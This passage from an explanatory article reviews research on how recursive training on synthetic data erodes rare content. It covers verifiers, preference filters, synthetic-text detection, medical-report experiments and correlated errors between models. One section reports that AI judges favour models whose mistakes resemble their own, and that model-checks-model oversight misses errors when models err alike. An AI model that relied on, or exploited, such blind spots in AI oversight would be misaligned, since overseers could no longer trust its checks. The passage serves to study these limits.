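More real data clearly helped, but when the synthetic images were noisy, even training data that was more than half real did not preserve typical bags. In that setting, they fell to 57% of their original share on average, while the share of images counted as bags stayed above 20%, so a developer who only counted bags would have missed the loss. The noise turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier mistook for bags and made many real-looking bags less typical.

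Rarer classes did worse. When bags made up 1.25% to 12.5% of the real pictures, the failure rate exceeded 20% in 15 of 16 settings without added noise, even though real pictures supplied up to 59% of the training data.

These rates would not carry over to a large dataset, because a training set of 128 pictures contains only about 13 typical bags even when a fifth of its pictures show bags. Random sampling can easily halve a number that small. More generally, a category can keep its share while its content changes. Zhang and colleagues also forecast the failure rates in the table from separate single-generation experiments, with an average error of 3.1 percentage points. Developers could use such forecasts to check a rare category before committing to several rounds of training, if they had defined the category in advance.

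### How checking stops errors from compounding

A verifier is a person, a program or another model that decides which synthetic examples to keep. Suppose each new model repeats every mistake in its training data and gets 5% of the correct examples wrong. Under replacement, 40% of the data would be wrong after ten rounds. If a verifier keeps 95% of correct outputs but only 10% of wrong ones, the wrong share settles at about 0.6%, because the verifier removes errors about as fast as the models add them.

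*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which Feng and colleagues scored generated text by how closely it matched a correct reference and kept the best matches. Their score, ROUGE, counts overlapping words and phrases, so a correct summary in unusual words can score badly. A verifier may therefore reduce errors and still discard valid variety.

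Some checks avoid this problem, including those in Microsoft AI's reinforcement learning, described in the previous section. A test of correctness accepts an unusual solution as readily as a common one. It helps less with rare skills, because it can only select from what the model produces. If a model solves one kind of problem in half its attempts, eight attempts have a 99.6% chance of including a success. If it solves another kind once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is 0.8%, so almost no successful examples of that kind enter the training data.

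### What selection by preference does

People who choose the outputs they like best also act as a filter, but they may reject perfectly good examples. Suppose a model writes 10% of its poems in free verse and the rest in rhyme. Readers see two random poems at a time and keep one. When the pair includes both kinds, they choose free verse 40% of the time. If b is the current share of free verse, its share of the kept poems is

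b² + 2b(1 − b)·0.4

Under replacement, free verse falls from 10% to 3.6% after five rounds and 1.2% after ten. The average reader is happier with each new model, but the minority who prefer free verse find less of it. If readers chose each kind equally often, with a probability of 0.5 for free verse instead of 0.4, its share would not change.

Qiao and colleagues cite a 2024 study of this process by Ferbach and colleagues as evidence that selecting outputs by preference makes their variance vanish as they move towards what people prefer. The effect resembles the sharpening described earlier, except that it favours the outputs people prefer rather than the more probable ones.

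### A filter that is harsher on rare cases

Quality filters can have the same effect even when nobody prefers common cases. For example, a filter might remove 5% of common items and 40% of valid rare ones, perhaps because the rare items look like mistakes. The table assumes that rare items make up 1% of the data at the start, that each model reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly, and that the filter is applied only to synthetic items.

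| Rounds | Replacement | 10% fresh real data, 90% new synthetic data | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.63% | 0.67% | 0.82% |
| 5 | 0.10% | 0.28% | 0.57% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.23% | 0.46% |

When each round's data replaces the previous round's, the rare items lose about 90% of their share every five rounds. With 10% fresh real data, their share stops falling at about 0.23%. Accumulating data slows the decline more at first but doesn't stop it, and after about 70 rounds the rare items' share would be smaller in the accumulated pool than in the data with 10% fresh content.

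The filter rejects 5.35% of the outputs in the first round, and this rate falls towards 5% as the rare items disappear. A developer could easily mistake the lower rate for a sign of better quality.

### Verifiers that know only their own data

Qiao and colleagues analyse a more general version of this problem. They consider institutions such as hospitals and banks, which may have little data and cannot legally pool it. For example, a hospital that treats only adults might reject realistic synthetic records of children because they look nothing like its own patients' records.

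The theorem assumes that each model is a bell curve in any number of dimensions and that the original data stays in the pool. Each round, the verifier keeps a fixed share of the model's outputs, those closest to an ideal item, u\*. The pool's mean moves to u\* and its variance shrinks to zero. Without selection, accumulation would have preserved almost all of the variance, as the earlier theorems show.

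The variance shrinks at least as fast as a power of the number of rounds, t^(−ψ). The one-dimensional case shows where ψ comes from. Suppose the mean has already reached u\*, and the kept outputs have a fraction v of the model's variance V_t. Adding one such batch to a pool of t equal batches gives

V_(t+1) = (t·V_t + v·V_t) / (t + 1) = V_t · (1 − (1 − v)/(t + 1))

Repeating this makes the variance fall like t^(−(1 − v)), so ψ is 1 − v. A lenient verifier that keeps the central 90% of outputs gives a v of about 0.62. The pool then has about 45% of its original variance after 10 rounds and 20% after 100. A stricter verifier has a smaller v and removes variety faster.

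This calculation does not require a poor reference. Variance vanishes even if u\* is the true centre of the data, because the verifier always prefers items close to a single ideal. A biased local reference causes a second kind of damage by moving the centre to the wrong place. The squared distance from the original distribution ends up at

‖u\* − μ₀‖² + total original variance

where μ₀ is the original mean. The first term comes from the biased reference and the second from the loss of variety. The theorem does not include new real data, which could stop the decline as it does in the filter example.

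Qiao and colleagues checked the result in simulations with 200 samples per round. Selection destroyed diversity under both replacement and accumulation, though more slowly under accumulation. In further experiments, selection with a local reference also failed when the data was skewed.

One proposed partial remedy is for institutions to build a shared reference without exchanging raw data. They do this using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. With it, they compute a barycentre, a distribution that is as close as possible to all of their own distributions. The verifier then scores synthetic data against this reference. In the experiments, this reduced the loss of diversity.

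A barycentre can still misrepresent a rare group, because it is not a mixture of everyone's data. If two institutions' data form equally wide bell curves centred on 0 and 10, the barycentre is a single bell curve centred on 5, where neither institution may have any data. Greater overall diversity therefore does not mean that a condition seen at only one hospital survives the filter.

### Learning from several models

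*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* tests whether different models can correct one another's errors. The study compared groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models, all starting as identical copies of OPT-125M or GPT-2. Each model in a group trained on a separate part of the same Wikipedia text. The researchers then pooled and shuffled the models' output, divided it equally among them and repeated the process for ten rounds. The total amount of data stayed the same, so each model in a larger group trained on less.

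A single model did best at first, but its perplexity on real text then rose quickly. Groups of 16 started badly and improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four did best for both types of model. Extending the OPT experiment to 20 rounds increased the best group size further. The advantage of using several models was larger with 350-million-parameter models, because the single model deteriorated more. This advantage persisted when 10% of the data in each round was real.

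The study measured average perplexity, so it does not show what happened to rare facts. Splitting the data among 16 models could help or harm them. A fact found in one document makes up 16 times as large a share of the data for the model that receives it, which may make that model more likely to learn it. But the other 15 models don't train on it in the first round, so if the one model doesn't reproduce it, the whole group loses it.

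Adding more models helps only if they contain different information, and commercial models are also less independent of each other than the ones in this experiment. Their developers crawl much of the same web, and different companies' chatbots often give similar answers.

### Detecting synthetic text and the cost of mistakes

Developers could limit the share of machine-written text or remove it if they could identify it. Turgeman and Tirer's theory suggests that perfect detection improves the accuracy of the average by at most a constant factor when less than half of the new data is synthetic. When more than half is synthetic, the benefit keeps growing as data accumulates. The machine-written share of the English web is probably below half, so the benefit for scraped text may currently be modest.

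Most detectors judge one document at a time. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, instead score a whole collection using three measurements:

- the variety of its vocabulary;
- how steeply the frequencies of its word sequences fall from common to rare;
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each document is.

Machine-written text tends to have a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare sequences, and the three models tend to agree about it more. If f is the list of measurements for a collection, the score is

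s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the same measurements in text from before chatbots were widespread. With only one measurement, s would be the number of standard deviations from that average. The covariance prevents the score from counting related measurements twice.

The researchers set the threshold by repeatedly sampling other clean text, so that only a chosen share of clean collections, such as 5%, would exceed it. A simpler threshold produced four times as many false alarms as intended. To clean a collection, the developer divides it into smaller parts, called shards, and removes those with the highest scores until the rest passes. This also removes any human writing in those shards.

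Myakala and colleagues tested the method for false alarms on legal, clinical and source-code text, which is naturally repetitive. These tests give no direct evidence about non-native writers, but there is reason for concern because someone writing in a second language may use a smaller vocabulary and more standard phrases, two of the signs the method uses. The score also counts differences in either direction, so a collection in an unusual dialect could exceed the threshold because its vocabulary is more varied than the clean text's.

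An overall false-alarm rate can hide large errors of this kind. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 20% of the pages from a group that writes one in every 200 human-written pages, and 1% of all other human-written pages. Removing the flagged pages deletes a fifth of the group's writing, yet the overall false-alarm rate is only 1.1%. Separate thresholds for each group would help, but setting them requires clean samples of each group's writing, which small communities may not have.

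Removing text can also do more harm than good. In a small fine-tuning test, Myakala and colleagues found that the synthetic text had not reduced accuracy, so they could not show that removing it helped. They did find a risk of harm when they removed more text than was actually synthetic.

Filtering text by its recorded origin avoids judging people by their style. A company can add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to its models' output, and Xie and Hu list filtering by watermark as a known countermeasure. But Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that few companies use watermarks, and text from models without them would pass through the filter. Archives from before ChatGPT are another option, but they can preserve only old rare facts.

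### Which tests measured rare content

Most tests of these safeguards used a single score for the whole distribution.

| Safeguard | Study | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh real data | Turgeman and Tirer | Overall error and image quality |
| Fresh real data | Zhang and colleagues | A less common class and its typical members |
| One real item per round | Jangjoo and colleagues | The parameters of simple models |
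| Ignoring confident predictions | Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues | Average benchmark scores and recall of training text |
| Selection with a shared reference | Qiao and colleagues | Overall diversity |
| Several models | *Epistemic diversity across language models* | Average perplexity |
| Removing detected text | Myakala and colleagues | Detection, false alarms by subject and accuracy |
| Representative batches | Wyllie and colleagues | Accuracy and balance between groups |

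The two studies that tracked particular groups both used small image models. None of the studies followed rare facts through several generations of a language model while testing a safeguard. Such a test would need a list of facts, a count of how often each appeared in the original data, and the same questions asked after every generation. Xie and Hu report that performance on rare names and unusual cases tends to decline early, so developers could use the test to decide when to stop and return to an earlier model.

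## What lost rare cases do to reliability in use

Suppose 2% of the queries an AI system receives are rare, and a new version handles them worse but handles the rest better.

| Queries | Share | Error before | Error after | Errors per million queries, before | Errors per million queries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 2% | 20% | 60% | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Other | 98% | 5% | 4% | 49,000 | 39,200 |
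| All | 100% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 53,000 | 51,200 |

The average improves even though the system now fails on most rare queries. Ordinary queries outnumber rare ones 49 to 1, so each point of improvement on ordinary queries can offset up to 49 points of decline on rare ones.

The new version makes 9,800 fewer errors on ordinary cases but 8,000 more on rare ones. It therefore does more harm overall if an error on a rare case does at least 1.23 times as much harm as one on an ordinary case. The ratio could be far higher in medicine, where unusual findings are often the ones that need urgent treatment.

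### Medical records and X-rays

*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments closest to real use. The researchers worry that hospitals use AI to draft reports, the drafts enter patients' records, and developers then train new models on those records. To simulate this, they trained a first model on real records, then four more generations under replacement, meaning that each was trained only on its predecessor's output. Every generation started from the same general-purpose model, so damage could pass between generations only through the data.

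In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 on 216,307 chest X-ray reports. By the fourth synthetic generation, the vocabulary of its reports had shrunk from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sampled reports, while pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts remained.

A second experiment is more worrying because every model in it was trained on real X-rays. He and colleagues gave each generation the same 9,781 images and replaced only the accompanying reports. The images still showed disease, but the reports used for training mentioned it less and less. Average detection of five serious conditions fell from 80% to 8%. The rate of reports that stated "no acute findings" despite a dangerous condition rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the decline came mainly from omissions. A doctor who reads about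 a fracture can look for it on the image, but has no reason to look again if the report omits it.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. In one passage, detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of images in which the models identify it rises from 34.2% to 95.2%, although they also class about 95% of images as normal. The second count may include phrases such as "no pneumothorax", but the paper treats the rise as hallucination. The paper also gives the fall in an overall safety score as both 55% and 70%, and the underlying scores match 55%. The general direction is clear, but the figures for individual conditions are unreliable.

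He and colleagues also describe the models as increasingly and wrongly confident, based mainly on perplexity. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 reports per generation, the last model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own text, meaning it predicted each next word with near certainty, and 211.5 on real reports. A hospital that tested such a model on recent AI-written records would see an excellent score. But low perplexity shows confidence about wording, which any model that repeats a template will have. It doesn't measure certainty about a diagnosis, so the rise in false reassurance is better evidence of danger to patients.

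Keeping some real data in training improved perplexity much more than it improved the content of the generated reports. When a quarter of each training set was real, final perplexity on real reports was 8.2, not far above the first model's level of about 5.4. Yet the generated reports used only 43 different words, compared with 62 when there was no real data. A filter that favoured unusual real reports, and synthetic reports that resembled real ones, raised the number of different words to 93.

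He and colleagues also trained image generators on 5,534 chest X-rays. Common conditions kept roughly their original share of the generated images, while pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) became rarer and the share of male patients grew. To measure the effect on diagnosis, they trained classifiers on either 5,000 synthetic or 5,000 real images and tested both on real ones. Compared with training on real images, training on synthetic ones lowered the chance that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, by 0.13 for lung lesions and 0.08 for fractures.

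Two doctors edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were acceptable, without knowing which generation of model had produced each one. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real records, 65% from the next generation and 88% from the last two. The 57% figure means that these models were far from ready for use even before any recursive training.

The study shows clearly what tail loss could look like in a hospital, but not how likely it is. The text models sampled at low temperatures and the X-ray models used beam search, so sharpening probably caused part of the damage. Nobody corrected the reports between generations, though clinicians should do so in practice.

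### Fluent text with wrong facts

In the medical experiments, the models' writing itself got worse, which gives users some warning. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for a stage when a model still writes well but has started to get facts wrong. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, for up to 14 generations on 8,000 short passages from Wikipedia, of which 25%, 50% or 100% were synthetic. After each generation, they asked the model 100 questions in each of five subjects from the MMLU exam, including geography, history and world religions.

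One paper divides the decline into three stages. In the first, the model's answers are mostly accurate. In the second, which the paper calls knowledge collapse, the model still answers in the right form and with high confidence but is wrong more often. In the third, accuracy falls to the level of guessing and the text becomes incoherent.

One question asked what motivated the Spanish in the Americas, according to a passage about Hernán Cortés. With 25% synthetic data, the fourth-generation model still answered correctly that it was expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.945. By the sixth generation, it wrongly answered "escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936, and the twelfth generation gave the same answer with a probability of 0.957. With only synthetic data, the model was writing nonsense by the fourth generation, with a probability of 0.078.

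Mixing in real data delayed the decline but also made it harder to notice, because a wrong answer with a probability of 0.95 looks the same as a right one, while low-probability gibberish is easy to catch.

Single examples are weak evidence, however. The starting model was the same in all three conditions, yet the published table shows it answering the Cortés question correctly in two and wrongly in the third. The starting model also got a question about Indian religion wrong, then answered it correctly after the first round of training.

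The experiment also had no condition with only real text. In the biography experiment described earlier, repeated training on human text lowered MMLU scores almost as much as training on synthetic text did, so part of the decline here may come from repeated training on a small collection. The questions cover standard school subjects, so the results show that a model can stay fluent after its answers become less accurate, but they don't show that it loses rare facts first.

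Keisha and colleagues slowed the decline in accuracy on one chosen subject, world religions, by selecting Wikipedia passages about it. Accuracy fell by 0.05 points per generation instead of 0.84, which over 14 generations is a loss of less than 1 point instead of about 12. This approach requires someone to know in advance which knowledge needs protection.

### Relevant variables that a system discards

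Prediction systems in fields such as genetics can lose information before the final model is trained. Zhang and Chen studied systems that first use labels from earlier models to select the most relevant variables. They tested the idea on a gene-expression dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 variables, using three selection rules and 100 random splits of the data.

Over the generations, the variables selected under all three rules drifted away from those selected with real labels. Zhang and Chen then gave the final model real labels but only the selected variables. Its predictions still got worse, so correct labels at the last step couldn't make up for the earlier errors in variable selection.

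They prove that the final error has two parts:

total error = loss from omitted variables + error in fitting the remaining ones

Better training reduces only the second part. The first part can be small if the remaining variables are closely correlated with the missing ones, but otherwise it sets a minimum for every later method.

In the simplest version of the theory, the variables are uncorrelated and each labelling model learns from r observations of p variables, with r smaller than p. On average, a fraction (r/p)^g of the original signal remains after g generations. If r is 80% of p, 33% of the signal remains after five generations. When a share α of the labels stays real, the gap between relevant and irrelevant variables settles at α times its original size instead of vanishing. With 10% real labels, the gap is a tenth of its original size, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many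 observations because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

A variable that matters only for a few patients correlates weakly with the outcome overall, so it would probably be among the first to be dropped. Zhang and Chen did not test this, and their results don't apply directly to language models, which don't select variables this way.

### Why a second model may miss the same errors

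Companies often use one model to check another's output. The check works best when the two models make different mistakes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. As Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

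Suppose the weaker model is wrong on 10% of false claims and the stronger one on 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of false claims, so the weaker model catches 90% of the stronger one's mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average for text answers in their tests, both are wrong on 2.1% and the weaker model catches only 57%.

Tail loss alone can produce such a correlation. Suppose two models with the error rates in the opening example answer yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent within each group of queries. Both models are wrong on 0.33% of all queries before the change and 0.88% afterwards, although each model's average error has improved. After the change, the 2% of queries that are rare account for 82% of the errors that neither model catches.

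*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answers, using 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

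Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers tempt both people and models more than others. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives each answer. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend.

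The study also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

Shared errors affect people when many organisations rely on models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen at random. Some of that difference is legitimate, because the employers were all filling the same job and a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere.

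Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. Every model got the same 5.2% of the problems wrong, about twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method that picks one of the models' answers can get those problems right. The figure rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the official answer would also make every model look wrong.

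The same pattern appears in a more specialised subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one or two models choose. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

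*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For human forecasters, it cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from other research, so the comparison is approximate.

Using a model from another company as a checker helps only a little. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' internal signals. But the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% under that method, and rose slightly under a second. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation.

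None of these studies shows that recursive training caused the shared errors. Models are also trained on many of the same human sources, so a fact missing from those sources is likely to be missing from all the models. Recursive training could add to the problem when developers train models on each other's text, or use a model that lacks a rare fact to select training examples.

### Tests that could catch the loss

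Developers can detect tail loss by scoring rare cases separately. About 20 rare cases per model are enough to detect a rise in error from 20% to 60%, and in the opening example a random test set of 1,000 queries would contain that many. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% takes about 1,100 rare cases per model, which would require about 55,000 random queries.

Developers need to test for lost rare cases both by subgroup and by rarity. A subgroup test compares results for different patients, languages or diseases, while a rarity test groups facts by how often they appeared in the original data. A model can do well on average for every subgroup and still lose the facts that appeared only once.

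Measured reliability also depends on the form of the test. When Keisha and colleagues put American history questions to models trained on half synthetic data, prompts for a short answer gave results above chance until about the eighth generation, but prompts with worked examples stopped working by the sixth. Automatic scoring can also mislead. One of their measures, which estimates whether an answer agrees with the correct one, rose in late generations because the model's long gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

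Researchers can find some errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Two models that both accept both claims must share at least one error. The method gives a minimum count of shared errors, since it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. If tail loss makes two models consistently wrong about a rare fact, this check will miss the error.

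Coverage measures, such as the recall measure Alemohammad and colleagues used for images, track how much of the original variety a model still produces. *SIGMA* (2026) instead converts a language model's outputs into embeddings and tracks whether they are contracting into a smaller region. The contraction was mild but steady over 50 generations, each trained from the same base model on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Such a measure can give an early warning without a list of rare cases, but it cannot identify which cases the model has lost.

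Simpler measures of variety, such as vocabulary size, can rise even as a model mentions specific conditions less often. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on eye-clinic notes, its vocabulary grew over the generations from 11,195 words to 37,456. Most of the growth was irrelevant material, and terms for the different types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

SynthSentry, the method by Myakala and colleagues for detecting synthetic text in a collection, is designed for rare cases but can still miss some of them. It discards the most extreme 10% of documents at each end before averaging its measurements. This keeps a few faulty documents from distorting the score, but the researchers acknowledge that it could also weaken the signal from a small number of unusual ones.

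### Forecasting the loss of a rare category

A developer would ideally know the risk before running several generations. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues, whose experiment with pictures of bags appears in the previous section, published a way to forecast it. A failure again means that the share of typical members has fallen by more than half after six rounds. The method has four steps:

1. Run a few short recursive pilots and save the models' outputs.
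2. Use these outputs and real data to build training sets with different numbers of rare examples, and train one new model on each.
3. Measure how many rare examples each new model produces and how often it falls below the failure threshold.
4. Combine these results with the exact probability of drawing each number of rare examples in a training set.

In its simplest form, the forecast is

risk = μ · P⁶ · h

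Here μ gives the starting probability of each number of rare examples, P gives the probability of moving from one number to another in one round, and h gives the chance of failure for each final number.

As a simplified example, suppose a training set has either enough examples of bags or too few. In each round, a set with enough has a 10% chance of producing one with too few, and a set with too few has a 30% chance of producing one with enough. If the first set has enough, the chance of having too few after six rounds is about 24%. If the final model fails 5% of the time when trained on enough examples and 60% of the time when trained on too few, its overall chance of failure is about 18%.

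Zhang and colleagues finalized their forecasts before running the full sequences. On simple two-dimensional data, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten types of generative model. For the tenth, a standard version of a diffusion method called DDIM, the average error was 16.4 points. That model kept changing from round to round in a way that single-generation training did not reveal. A separate check over several rounds can detect this kind of drift, but the researchers applied it to DDIM only after the forecast had failed.

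On the clothing pictures, the forecast's average error was 3.1 points, compared with 10.8 for a simpler forecast that assumed each model would copy the proportions in its training data. A forecast with an error of 3.1 points can distinguish a 10% risk from a 40% risk, but not 18% from 22%.

The method still needs short recursive pilots, so a single generation isn't enough. The tests used only training sets of 128 examples and included no language models or large image generators. The method also forecasts only the categories that someone has defined, and a language model's training data contains an enormous number of categories.

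### Evidence on deployed frontier models

No study appears to have shown that recursive training has made a deployed frontier model lose rare content. The experiments that found clear damage used small models, replaced earlier training data with model output, or did both. Research on whether language models collapse, and how severely, is fragmented, according to *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* by Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues. Teams use different tools and measures, and Minchev and colleagues are developing a common testing framework, collapsebench, to make results comparable.

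Frontier models became more capable overall throughout 2026 while developers used large amounts of synthetic data, which is strong evidence against a broad collapse in performance. It is much weaker evidence that models still handle rare cases well, because average performance can rise while performance on rare cases falls sharply. Wright and colleagues found that newer models made a wider range of claims, which is somewhat more relevant, but their study covered well-documented topics.

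Unreliable answers from current models are not evidence of recursive training, because ordinary randomness is enough to explain why a model that usually answers a question correctly may fail when it has to be right on every try. If it is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, it will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time.

A convincing test would involve asking successive models from one developer the same questions about rare facts, with web search turned off so that retrieved pages could not hide gaps in what the models had learned. Other changes, such as stricter filtering or different post-training, could also cause a decline in accuracy. To isolate the effect of synthetic data, the developer would have to train two models that differed only in whether their training data included it, then compare their errors on those facts. Outsiders lack the training data and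 computing power to do this.
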